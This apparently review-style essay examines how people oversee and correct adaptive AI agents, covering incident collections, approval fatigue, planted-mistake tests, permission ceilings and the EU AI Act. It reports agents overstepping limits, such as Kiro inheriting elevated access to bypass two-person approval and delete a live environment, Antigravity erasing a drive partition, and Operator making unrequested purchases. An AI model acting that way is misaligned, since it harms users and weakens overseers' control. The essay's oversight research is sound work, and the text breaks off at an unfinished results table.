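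Whether a user can undo an agent's action depends on what the action leaves behind. Antigravity, a Google coding agent, was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but erased an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed a different member from a waiting list and couldn't put that person back.

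An undo button on the agent's screen would not have helped in either case. Designers make an agent's actions reversible mostly by restricting what it may do. For instance, they might let an email agent move messages to a bin that empties after 30 days but never delete them. For the parent, this could mean an agent that buys only refundable tickets unless told otherwise, though the parent would usually pay more for them.

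A control can exist and still fail, as happened with Amazon's Kiro, another coding agent. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, assigned Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted the environment to rebuild it, and an AWS service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent, so no control in its interface could have helped them. Wang and colleagues relied on a public repository that summarises press coverage, so the details are second-hand. They add that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review rules only afterwards.

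### What 695 incidents can show

These stories come from a larger collection by Wang and colleagues, who searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents for agents. They excluded cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure or no interaction with people, which left 695. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, or failure modes, and an incident could belong to more than one.

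They also coded each incident for autonomy, based on the role people actually had when the failure happened. In low-autonomy incidents, someone directed the work or took part in each step, roughly like the operator and collaborator roles described earlier. In high-autonomy incidents, the agent took the lead, and people only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost completely on autonomy.

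There were 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. The table lists the failure modes most directly related to control and their shares of all incidents at each level of autonomy.

| Failure mode | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control: no easy way to pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
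| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Failed intervention or handoff to a person | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Overextended authority | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

Agents differ most clearly from chatbots in how much time the user has to intervene. A user can usually ignore a chatbot's mistake, but an agent may finish acting before anyone can react. The most frequent failure mode, with 261 incidents, was the agent going beyond what the user had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent with no access to payment would have returned a list.

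Behavioural drift, the mode closest to adaptation, occurs when repeated interaction moves an agent's behaviour away from its intended role or from what the user currently wants. Only 13 of the 695 incidents combine it with high autonomy. Wang and colleagues describe one in which customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending machine to lower its prices to zero and give away stock until the business went broke. That agent gave in to the people it served rather than repeating one user's old habit. The collection therefore documents many failures of control, but very few resemble the parent's problem.

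The collection also can't show how often any failure happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The 36 high-autonomy incidents of insufficient control could come from a million tasks or from many billions. The collection favours severe and newsworthy cases, so a parent who spends a night in an airport because of a bad booking won't appear in it. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it misses more than 200 incidents even within the two repositories.

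Comparing the columns is also risky because the collection runs from 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy incidents fall mostly in its later years, so the table partly compares old systems with new ones. It mixes chatbots with agents too, since Wang and colleagues count companion chatbots, smart speakers and Tesla's Autopilot as agents. They draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts.

Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company sets the agent up, not only on the model. The cases make this plausible, and the eggs are a good example. But they compared different incidents after the fact. A direct test would give one model the same task under several set-ups, as they recommend for future evaluations.

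### The abilities in Article 14

The European Union's AI Act has its own list of what people need to oversee an AI system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to give whoever oversees the system certain abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. These abilities correspond more closely to some parts of controllability than to others.

| Part of controllability | Nearest ability in Article 14 |
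|---|---|
| Knowing what the agent has learned | Understanding the system's capacities and limitations |
| Seeing what it does and plans | Monitoring its operation and detecting anomalies |
| Redirecting it | Intervening in its operation, or overriding its output |
| Stopping it | Using a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt |
| Undoing its acts | Reversing its output |
| Making a correction last | None |

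Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The requirement that the system halt "in a safe state" covers the case where someone stops an agent after it has given up an old plane seat but before it has booked the new one.

Some of the matches are loose. "Reversing the output" suits a decision, such as a refused loan, better than an action that has already changed something. The parent can understand the system's general limitations without knowing that it has stored "prefers the cheapest fare". The list seems to be written for a trained employee who supervises a system that judges other people, and such a system has little need for a user model.

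The article applies only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, and *Annex III* lists the other uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the assessment of students. The annex doesn't mention personal agents that book or shop, so the article most likely doesn't apply to the parent's agent. It would apply to an assistant that a company sells for filtering job applications.

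Nobody has to comply yet with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. *Article 113*, which sets the start dates, now gives 2 December 2027 for the first group of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* identifies this group as the uses listed in Annex III and gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

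European law requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Lawmakers evidently accept that more autonomy calls for more safeguards, but a law is a policy judgement and not evidence that the claim is true.

### Controls over what the agent has learned

Article 14 is weakest on the user model, where the parent's trouble started. A user can have up to four controls over the model: viewing it, editing it, deleting from it and switching it off. In 1997, Maes included "Make the user model available to the user" on a slide of design principles, and Shneiderman replied that he didn't see most agent research doing this.

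Many LLM agents store what they learn about a user as plain text, which makes it easier to view. A user can understand an entry such as "prefers QQ Music", but not a list of numbers or the weights of a trained model. The list of entries may still be incomplete, because an agent that also searches old conversations when a request comes in can draw new conclusions that aren't on the list.

Editing an entry changes the record but doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave differently. Suppose the parent adds "only when travelling alone" to the entry about cheap fares. The tests of HabitusMem showed that an agent can store such a restriction and still ignore it. A user who sees the corrected entry on the screen has little reason to suspect this.

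Turning off an agent's memory can mean that it stops recording new information but keeps using the old, that it ignores what it has stored but keeps it for later, or that it erases everything. ChatGPT lets users disable memory and personalisation. Wang and colleagues, citing a repository entry, report that in 2025 it began to address people by first names they had never given it, which it had inferred from earlier conversations. It did this even to users who had disabled both settings. A first name is a small matter, but those users had reason to think that ChatGPT wasn't keeping any such inference.

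To remove what the agent inferred, a user has to delete both the stored inference and the records it came from. If the parent deletes the entry "prefers the cheapest fare" but leaves the 40 bookings in the history, the agent can infer the preference again. If the parent deletes only the bookings, the entry remains and the agent still follows it.

An agent can also base one inference on another. From a few messages, it might infer that the user has a small child, and then that the user wants short journeys, family rooms and no calls after eight in the evening. If the user deletes the inference about the child, the other three remain unless the agent has recorded where they came from. HabitusMem stores the evidence with each claim, so its developers could add a function that finds every claim based on a deleted one. They would still have to decide what happens to a claim with two sources when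 the user deletes only one of them.

If a developer has trained the model itself on a user's behaviour, the habit is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, so there is no entry to delete. The developer can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or train it to suppress the pattern, which may leave traces.

Deleted information can also come back from copies kept elsewhere. Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 collections of code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after their owners had deleted them or made them private, because it could access cached versions. In another case, Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the result, but it was back after three days. Both cases involve general information rather than a user model, but a personal agent that keeps backups,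 summaries and search indexes could bring back a deleted record of a user's habit in the same way.

An agent that keeps a note of each withdrawn preference, as HabitusMem does, never fully erases that preference. A user may not mind the note if they wanted the agent to stop suggesting cheap flights, but they probably would if they had deleted something about an illness.

The parent may not be able to tell whether a deletion has worked, even by asking the agent to suggest a flight. The web agents that Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied leaned towards cheap products even when they had no information about the user. If the agent offers the cheapest fare again, it may still be following the old habit, or it may have lost all its information about the parent and gone back to its default.

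## How reliance weakens the user's supervision

All of these controls depend on the parent noticing a mistake. An old argument about automation predicts that people who supervise a good machine notice less and less. For an agent that learns a user's habits, it goes like this:

1. An agent that adapts well makes fewer mistakes.
2. When mistakes are rare, the user looks for them less carefully.
3. A user who seldom checks the work, or does it, gets worse at spotting mistakes.
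4. So the mistakes that remain mostly pass unnoticed.

The conclusion is about the share of mistakes that get through, and the number that get through may still fall. The earlier example, in which wrong bookings fell from 20 a year to 3, assumed that the parent had caught all 20, which few people would. If the parent had caught 18, 2 would have got through, and the parent could miss 2 of the later 3 without being worse off. A parent who had caught only 10 would be better off with the improved agent even without reading another itinerary, so reliance does the most damage to users who supervised well to begin with.

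### From control rooms to phones

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator's skills fade without use, and the operator needs them most when the machine fails. One of her ironies is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice.

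Later researchers studied automation complacency, or checking a system too little because it is usually right. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) draw on this work, on Bainbridge and on studies of drivers who must take over from an automated car. They conclude that people who monitor a competent system tend to become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex.

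Most of this research concerns trained operators, who have a lot of support. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a scheduling agent, notes that the work of flying a plane is spread over two pilots, an autopilot, instruments, ground control and maintenance crews, with checklists that change after incidents. The parent has a phone, a few spare minutes and no training in supervising a booking agent. Nobody else is checking the agent either, so complacency could well set in sooner.

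Ordinary users have an easier task than plant operators, who may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a complex machine. The parent only has to see that a night in an airport is a bad idea with a baby, and that judgement probably doesn't fade. But knowledge of the alternatives does fade, and after two years without comparing fares the parent may not realise that a direct flight costs only slightly more.

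There is little direct evidence that ordinary users lose supervisory skill. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu) cites Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools left more of their thinking to the tools and did worse on critical thinking. The survey can't establish cause and effect, and it didn't study agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students with coding agents did better on their initial task but understood the code less well. This study is more relevant because it is hard to supervise changes to code you don't understand.

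### One dangerous command

The evidence that attention declines is better, and it comes mostly from programmers. Their agents ask for permission so often that users scrutinize the requests less, a decline called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Some users chose a setting that turns off all the prompts.

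Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The share who caught the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

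Supervision declined steeply, but it was already poor at the start. The share of dangerous commands that got through rose from 83% to 95%, an increase that would have been offset if the agent had proposed 13% fewer of them. Session length therefore doesn't explain most of the failure. The testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, found the prompts hard to read, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so independent replication would be useful.

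### What programmers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested whether the result ran.

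The participants were volunteers describing their own behavior, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This extra checking helps when a bad action looks unusual, but the parent's wrong flight looks like the 40 before it.

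When a user is tired, explicit approval can be as poor a guide to their wishes as silence. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. If a user, like the testers late in a session, approves every right action and 95% of wrong ones, they are only about 1.05 times as likely to approve a right action as a wrong one.

### Where comfort grows and where it doesn't

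Long and colleagues built DoubleAgents, a system that organises university seminars. It tracks who has replied, proposes a plan, and drafts and sends emails. The user approves or edits each step, and the system turns the edits into written policies and email templates for next time. When its policies don't cover a reply, such as a first request to speak by video, it stops and asks the user.

Ten people aged 21 to 30, all daily users of generative AI, used it for an hour on each of two consecutive days to schedule four speakers across four dates. A language model played the speakers. The participants rated how comfortable they were handing over each kind of work on a scale from 1 to 7.

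| Work handed to the agent | Before the first session | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as tracking replies and choosing next steps | about 5 | about 6.5 |
| Drafting emails | about 5.7 | about 6.8 |
| Drafting and sending emails | about 3 | about 4.3 |

Comfort with sending rose clearly for first invitations, which are fairly formulaic, and modestly for follow-ups and confirmations. It did not change significantly for emails that ask a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that such requests usually fall outside the plan and the policies. To write one, the agent has to work out what is unclear and which question to ask.

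This is mildly reassuring, because the participants kept control of the step that needed the most judgement. But Long and colleagues measured comfort, not whether participants still caught mistakes. Some had begun to check less. One planned to look at the communication history instead of reading each reply, and another skimmed the other features because the system flagged whatever it couldn't handle.

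Skimming is safe only if the detector flags what the user needs to check. In a separate test on 100 messages, it was right about 93% of the time, and some of its errors would have led only to needless questions. A bigger problem for an adaptive agent is that the detector looks for situations no policy covers. If the parent had a policy of always taking the cheapest fare, the flight with a night in the airport would comply with it, and the agent would have no reason to stop.

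### When nobody looks at the files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent asked but the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. Some reports involved both.

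Even a short approval prompt can be uninformative. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains, though the command looks routine. Other prompts show several lines of code for a one-word change. Zhong and colleagues argue that a stream of such prompts drives people to allow everything, since they may otherwise have to answer hundreds in one session.

The 80 reports don't show that a prompt would have prevented all 80 accidents. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when the agent asked. The user's part also overlapped with other causes. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, and the software around it was one in 218.

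Users noticed the problem at once in 83% of the reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack and recorded when it was noticed. People rarely report damage they haven't seen, so this figure is only weak evidence against the claim that mistakes pass unnoticed. Many users also noticed too late. In 40% of cases with a known outcome, the user had a loss they could not fully recover from.

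### Less supervision or a different kind

In early 2026 Anthropic measured how people supervise Claude Code in practice. According to Blockchain News, new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from its user.)

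CFA UK's repost, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, gives Anthropic's interpretation of the findings, which is that experienced users stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and step in when needed. On this reading, they supervise differently and perhaps better. A programmer who watches for signs of trouble may catch more problems than one who clicks through 100 approval prompts.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command or make a similar change, but 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently do read when asked about something they have a view on. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end and 51% set limits in advance, though 40% also let it run with little active monitoring.

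The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent, so the rate should rise even if attention stays the same or falls somewhat. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which it gets wrong more often. The people who reach 750 sessions are also probably those the tool suits.

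The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost, includes Anthropic's caveat that part of the increase in automatic approval may just be people setting up the product as they like it, since the default was to ask every time. Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened less over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or the staff may have paid less attention. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes they missed.

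The rival interpretation is plausible for programmers who sit beside the agent for hours and can see it going wrong. It is much less plausible for the parent, because a booking may take a minute in the background, with nothing to watch and no time to interrupt. If the parent doesn't read the itinerary, no other supervision replaces that check.

### Fewer questions and clearer ones

The most developed remedy is to ask less often and to ask about effects. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, does this in three ways:

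- It holds all changes in a temporary layer, so the agent can work without asking. The user sees a list of changed files at the end and keeps or discards the changes.
- It saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so that the agent can undo its own mistakes.
- It asks the user before an access that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. The question names the file, whatever command the agent used to reach it.

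Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour. For example, one script copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent assumed was part of the job. YoloFS still held back the changes in all 3 tasks for the user to review.

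The agent removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the user with the ones that look reasonable. These are the hardest to spot, and because there are few of them, the user gets little practice at spotting them.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code required user input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS. Because a script answered all the prompts, choosing "allow" whenever it could, the experiment doesn't show whether people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

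In Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

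This kind of check suits commands that would be dangerous for almost anyone. Many travellers will happily spend a night in an airport to save money, so a general check has little reason to stop the parent's booking. Only the parent can say that the booking is wrong, and that could be easier with a summary of its effects, such as "Two changes, one night in an airport, and your first overnight connection with a child", than with just a fare and a button.

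Giving users more information doesn't always help them supervise an agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skip the agent's account of its reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overloaded, although 58% want a lasting record of what it did. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should highlight important and unexpected actions and the resources the agent used. The summaries in YoloFS helped an agent notice damage, but Zhong and colleagues did not test whether they help people.

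### Planted mistakes

A company can test whether its reviewers still notice mistakes by planting some. Hsu and colleagues propose these tests, which they call habituation tests, for banks and other financial firms. The system occasionally shows a reviewer a proposed action that is materially wrong, and blocks it if the reviewer approves. The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch is a direct measure of their attention. The firm would also track how long reviewers take to approve actions and how often they edit or reject them.

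The result would affect how the firm classifies the agent. Hsu and colleagues define one level of autonomy as that in which a person approves every material action. If the logs show that people approve actions by reflex, the agent counts as one level more autonomous, regardless of its settings.

Hsu and colleagues report no results from using these tests. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can work, since Anthropic planted one command per tester and got a clear answer. But reliably measuring how many mistakes one person catches takes several tests. Someone who catches half of all mistakes will miss five in a row about 3% of the time, so five misses in a row are good evidence that a person catches fewer than half. Five tests would add little work for a bank clerk who approves hundreds of actions a week, but they would take up nearly half the year's bookings for a parent who flies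 once a month.

An adaptive agent could also use the tests to learn how often the parent notices a wrong booking, and so how much weight to give the parent's silence or approval. It would have to avoid recording the approval of a planted mistake as a preference. The tests may also keep people alert by making mistakes less rare. The user should agree to them in advance, because an agent that secretly proposes bad flights gives people a good reason to stop trusting it.

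### Tasks the user keeps doing

Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if it preserves people's practical capacity to supervise, understand and judge. He lists periodic reviews and active confirmations as signs that it does. The argument is conceptual, and he offers no evidence that either practice preserves this capacity. Confirmations would not preserve it if people clicked them by reflex.

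Practice would have to involve some real decisions. The closest example is the simulation in DoubleAgents, which compresses weeks of correspondence into minutes and presents users with awkward cases, such as a speaker who asks for funding. Two organisers rehearsed this way for at least two hours before they used the system for three real events, and approved every action themselves. One said the simulation "cannot be skipped". However, few people would spend two hours practising before using an agent to book a flight.

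The parent could instead choose every tenth flight personally. This would keep the parent roughly informed about fares and journey times. It would also give the agent better evidence than approvals do, because the parent would be choosing among all the flights rather than just accepting a suggestion. If the parent's goals changed, these choices would reveal it within ten trips, though the agent would have to give them more weight than routine approvals. The parent would lose a tenth of the time the agent was supposed to save.

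## Permissions that are limited, earned and withdrawn

A parent who has stopped reading itineraries can still limit the damage by deciding in advance what the agent may buy. This works only if the agent can't widen those limits itself, so its prediction of what the parent wants has to stay separate from what the parent has authorised.

### Predicting a yes and getting one

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, separates how well an item suits the user from how far the agent may go on its own. The agent can be allowed to buy automatically, required to confirm first, or barred from buying. The dangerous case is when an item suits the user well but the agent has too little evidence to buy it without asking. A personalisation test that measures only how well the item fits would count an automatic purchase in this case as a success.

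A preference can turn into a permission without anyone deciding that it should. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes how a preference for fast checkout can build up over many routine purchases until the agent treats it as permission to skip the confirmation.

Some researchers want agents to predict a user's answer to certain permission requests instead of asking. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) trains a model to make these predictions. There is a reasonable case for this, since a user who would have said yes loses nothing when the agent doesn't ask, and fewer requests mean less approval fatigue.

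But a model that learns from approvals also learns the mistakes in them. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would have approved it for the same 86%.

The agent also helps produce the evidence used to judge it. If approvals earn it more authority, it can collect them by proposing only easy things. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) deals with this by having the user set a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority. Performance moves that authority up or down below the ceiling but never raises the ceiling. The evidence can then be fairly rough, because the ceiling limits the harm that misleading evidence can cause.

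If an agent wrongly concludes that the parent doesn't care about price, a ceiling of $250 per ticket limits the waste to at most $250 per ticket. The ceiling doesn't stop the agent from booking a cheap flight that includes a night in an airport, so the parent's permission has to limit more than price.

### What a standing permission contains

A standing permission lets an agent take future actions without asking the user each time. It needs a scope, an amount, a duration, conditions and a way to withdraw it.

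*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, gives examples of the first three. An agent might have permission to trade one class of asset but not another, for up to $10,000, until a set date. A public register would hold these limits, and a transaction outside them would fail like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditional delegation, which is valid only while some condition holds, and treats a time limit as one such condition.

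*Delegation Rights* (2026) says that withdrawing an agent's permission should cancel its credentials, stop any pending actions and, where applicable, trigger the deletion of data, without closing the user's own account.

For the flight example, a permission might look like this:

| Part | The parent's permission |
|---|---|
| Scope | Buy economy tickets for trips in the parent's calendar that the parent is making alone |
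| Amount | At most $250 per ticket and $1,000 in total |
| Duration | Six months or six tickets, whichever comes first |
| Conditions | At most one change, no night in an airport, free cancellation for 24 hours |
| Withdrawal | A button removes the agent's access to the payment card and stops bookings in progress. The permission also lapses if a child appears on any of the parent's bookings, if the parent's address or employer changes, or if the parent overrides two tickets |

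The total matters because an agent that cannot buy one $500 ticket could still buy two $250 tickets under a per-ticket limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that track an agent's past actions and remaining budget to block such combinations. It also describes a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as any independent authorisation remains. In such a system, withdrawing this permission may not end the agent's access if the parent has also granted a general permission for travel.

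Software can check for each event that ends the permission. Even a baby on a parent's lap normally has to be on the booking, so the permission would end with the first family trip. But the parent may now also want shorter journeys when travelling alone, to be home before bedtime, and no booking or address would show that.

The time limit caps the number of mistakes in this case. Suppose the parent flies alone once a month, the child is born at a random point in the six months, and the parent never notices a wrong booking. The agent makes about three wrong bookings on average, and at most six, before it has to ask for a renewal. The earlier agent that counted silence as approval made at least 26, even though that parent noticed one mistake in five.

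Renewing a permission can itself become a habit. If the parent renews without thinking half the time, the average number of wrong bookings rises from three to nine. An open question, such as "What has changed since the spring?", would probably work better than a "renew" button.

A permission can also become outdated before it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorisation decay and gives the example of access that is still valid after the task is finished. It recommends limiting the number of uses and withdrawing permission when certain events occur, but warns that asking users to renew too often pushes them to grant broad permissions, with every approval remembered.

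Approvals of single actions shouldn't add up to a standing permission. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a company's agent may make a $3,800 payment by itself, but a larger one needs approval from an employee named Jane. Her approval covers only that payment, and the agent's next proposal faces the same limits. By this rule, the parent's 40 approvals authorised only those 40 flights.

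### Hedwig, where approvals buy autonomy

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a programming agent of that name that learns from a developer's reactions when to interrupt:

1. The developer can state rules in ordinary language. Hedwig turns each one into either a hard constraint, such as never writing to a certain folder, or softer guidance, and shows its interpretation for confirmation.
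2. Hedwig records approvals, refusals, corrections and how carefully the developer reviews changes.
3. When the underlying language model proposes an action, separate software first checks the hard constraints.
4. If the action passes, a small statistical model scores it on 13 features, including the size of the change, how risky that kind of change is, earlier approvals and refusals, and the language model's own confidence.
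5. In the published demonstration, Hedwig carries out actions that score above 0.90 silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it carries them out and lists them for later inspection. Below 0.20, it stops and asks.
6. The developer's decision adjusts the statistical model, so five approvals of changes to one file make a question about that file less likely next time.

The developer can withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to the program's public interface, without erasing the rest of the history.

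Within the hard constraints, the user's habits therefore determine how much authority Hedwig has. A developer who approves at least 90% of actions also gets fewer check-ins and can skip the review of low-risk plans. A typical Claude Code user rejects about 3% of approval requests, and so would qualify even without reading them.

The lower threshold is also permissive. If the score accurately estimates the chance that the developer would approve, Hedwig goes ahead with actions that have only a 30% chance of approval. Under the earlier rule, where the threshold for acting is 1 − c/L, a threshold of 0.20 is right only if a mistake is 1.25 times as bad as a question. That may suit code that a developer can easily restore, but it would be far too low for buying a plane ticket, and Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible.

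Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. They gave it 20 invented past decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, replayed three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same developers. Another language model judged which changes each developer would want to review.

| Agent and developer | Check-ins | Required check-ins made |
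|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Code, no instructions | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | none required |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | none required |

Claude Code missed two changes that it was explicitly instructed to raise. But this was a single run with no real developers, and Shukla and colleagues left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts.

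The weights that Hedwig learned also raise doubts. In a separate demonstration with three fictional developers, the weight on the language model's confidence moved towards automatic approval for all three, so the more confident the model is, the more of its changes are approved automatically. Contrary to what one would expect, the weight on risky kinds of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one.

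### The Digital Apprentice, where a person signs off

Weber and Taneja (2026) propose in *The Digital Apprentice* that an agent's authority should grow one skill at a time. The agent begins by only observing. With a person's authorisation, it moves on to writing drafts that the person reviews in full, then to producing outputs that the person approves before they take effect, and finally to working alone under monitoring. These stages resemble the five levels of autonomy described earlier, but Weber and Taneja also specify what moves an agent between stages.

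They group the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculate the share that a person had to correct in each. After the first drafting stage, promotion requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It is also below a fixed limit.
- If the firm has a validated way to score quality, enough of the outputs score well.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

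The system lowers the agent's authority automatically, without authorisation, if the correction rate rises too far or the agent encounters unfamiliar cases. To regain that authority, the agent has to qualify again and receive a new authorisation.

The user's habits count as evidence here, but they can't give the agent more permissions on their own. Unlike Hedwig, this approach has the user make one decision about the skill as a whole. A tired user could approve this by reflex too, but users are more likely to think about a rare question covering a whole skill than about the hundredth question on a single action.

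Under this formula, the parent's agent can't qualify because it has never needed a correction, while an agent that began badly and improved can. After 40 approvals, the correction rate for the parent's agent is zero in all four windows of ten bookings, so it never falls. This is presumably an oversight, and a designer could fix it by exempting agents whose rate is already low.

Suppose the parent has authorised the agent to book alone, and the agent is demoted if the parent corrects more than one in ten bookings. After the birth, the parent notices only one in every five wrong bookings. The second correction then comes between the sixth and tenth wrong booking, and the agent can no longer book alone until the parent restores its authority.

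A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planting mistakes periodically, as Hsu and colleagues do for banks. Their conditions don't limit how much an agent may spend at the top stage or for how long, so a user would still need to set those limits.

ADAPT, the software layer that puts the framework into practice, generates several candidate answers, scores each on six qualities such as grounding and actionability, and shows the best one to a person. It stores the person's corrections and uses them in later prompts. When scores fall, it is meant to determine whether the person's methods have changed, the agent has got worse or the scoring standard has shifted. It observes more and collects new examples if the person's methods have changed, and returns to an earlier version of the agent and increases review if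 the agent has got worse.

In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per test, the average score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after ADAPT had learned the expert's methods. The score fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic and returned to 0.957 after a change of technique. A language model gave all the scores. The pilot tested answer quality and involved no promotions or demotions, so the part of the framework that governs authority remains untested.

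### When people write the rules themselves

Many designers hope that users will set limits in advance and so face fewer questions later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered study, which means that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data came in. (Yan is not the Yang whose experiments on cancelled decisions came up earlier.)

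The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a trip to the airport and the follow-up to the trip. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, and Yan calls these overreach. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

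- Per-action approval: they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Automatic review: a language model had allowed eight actions beforehand and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- User-written policy: they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

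| Result | Per-action approval | Automatic review | User-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
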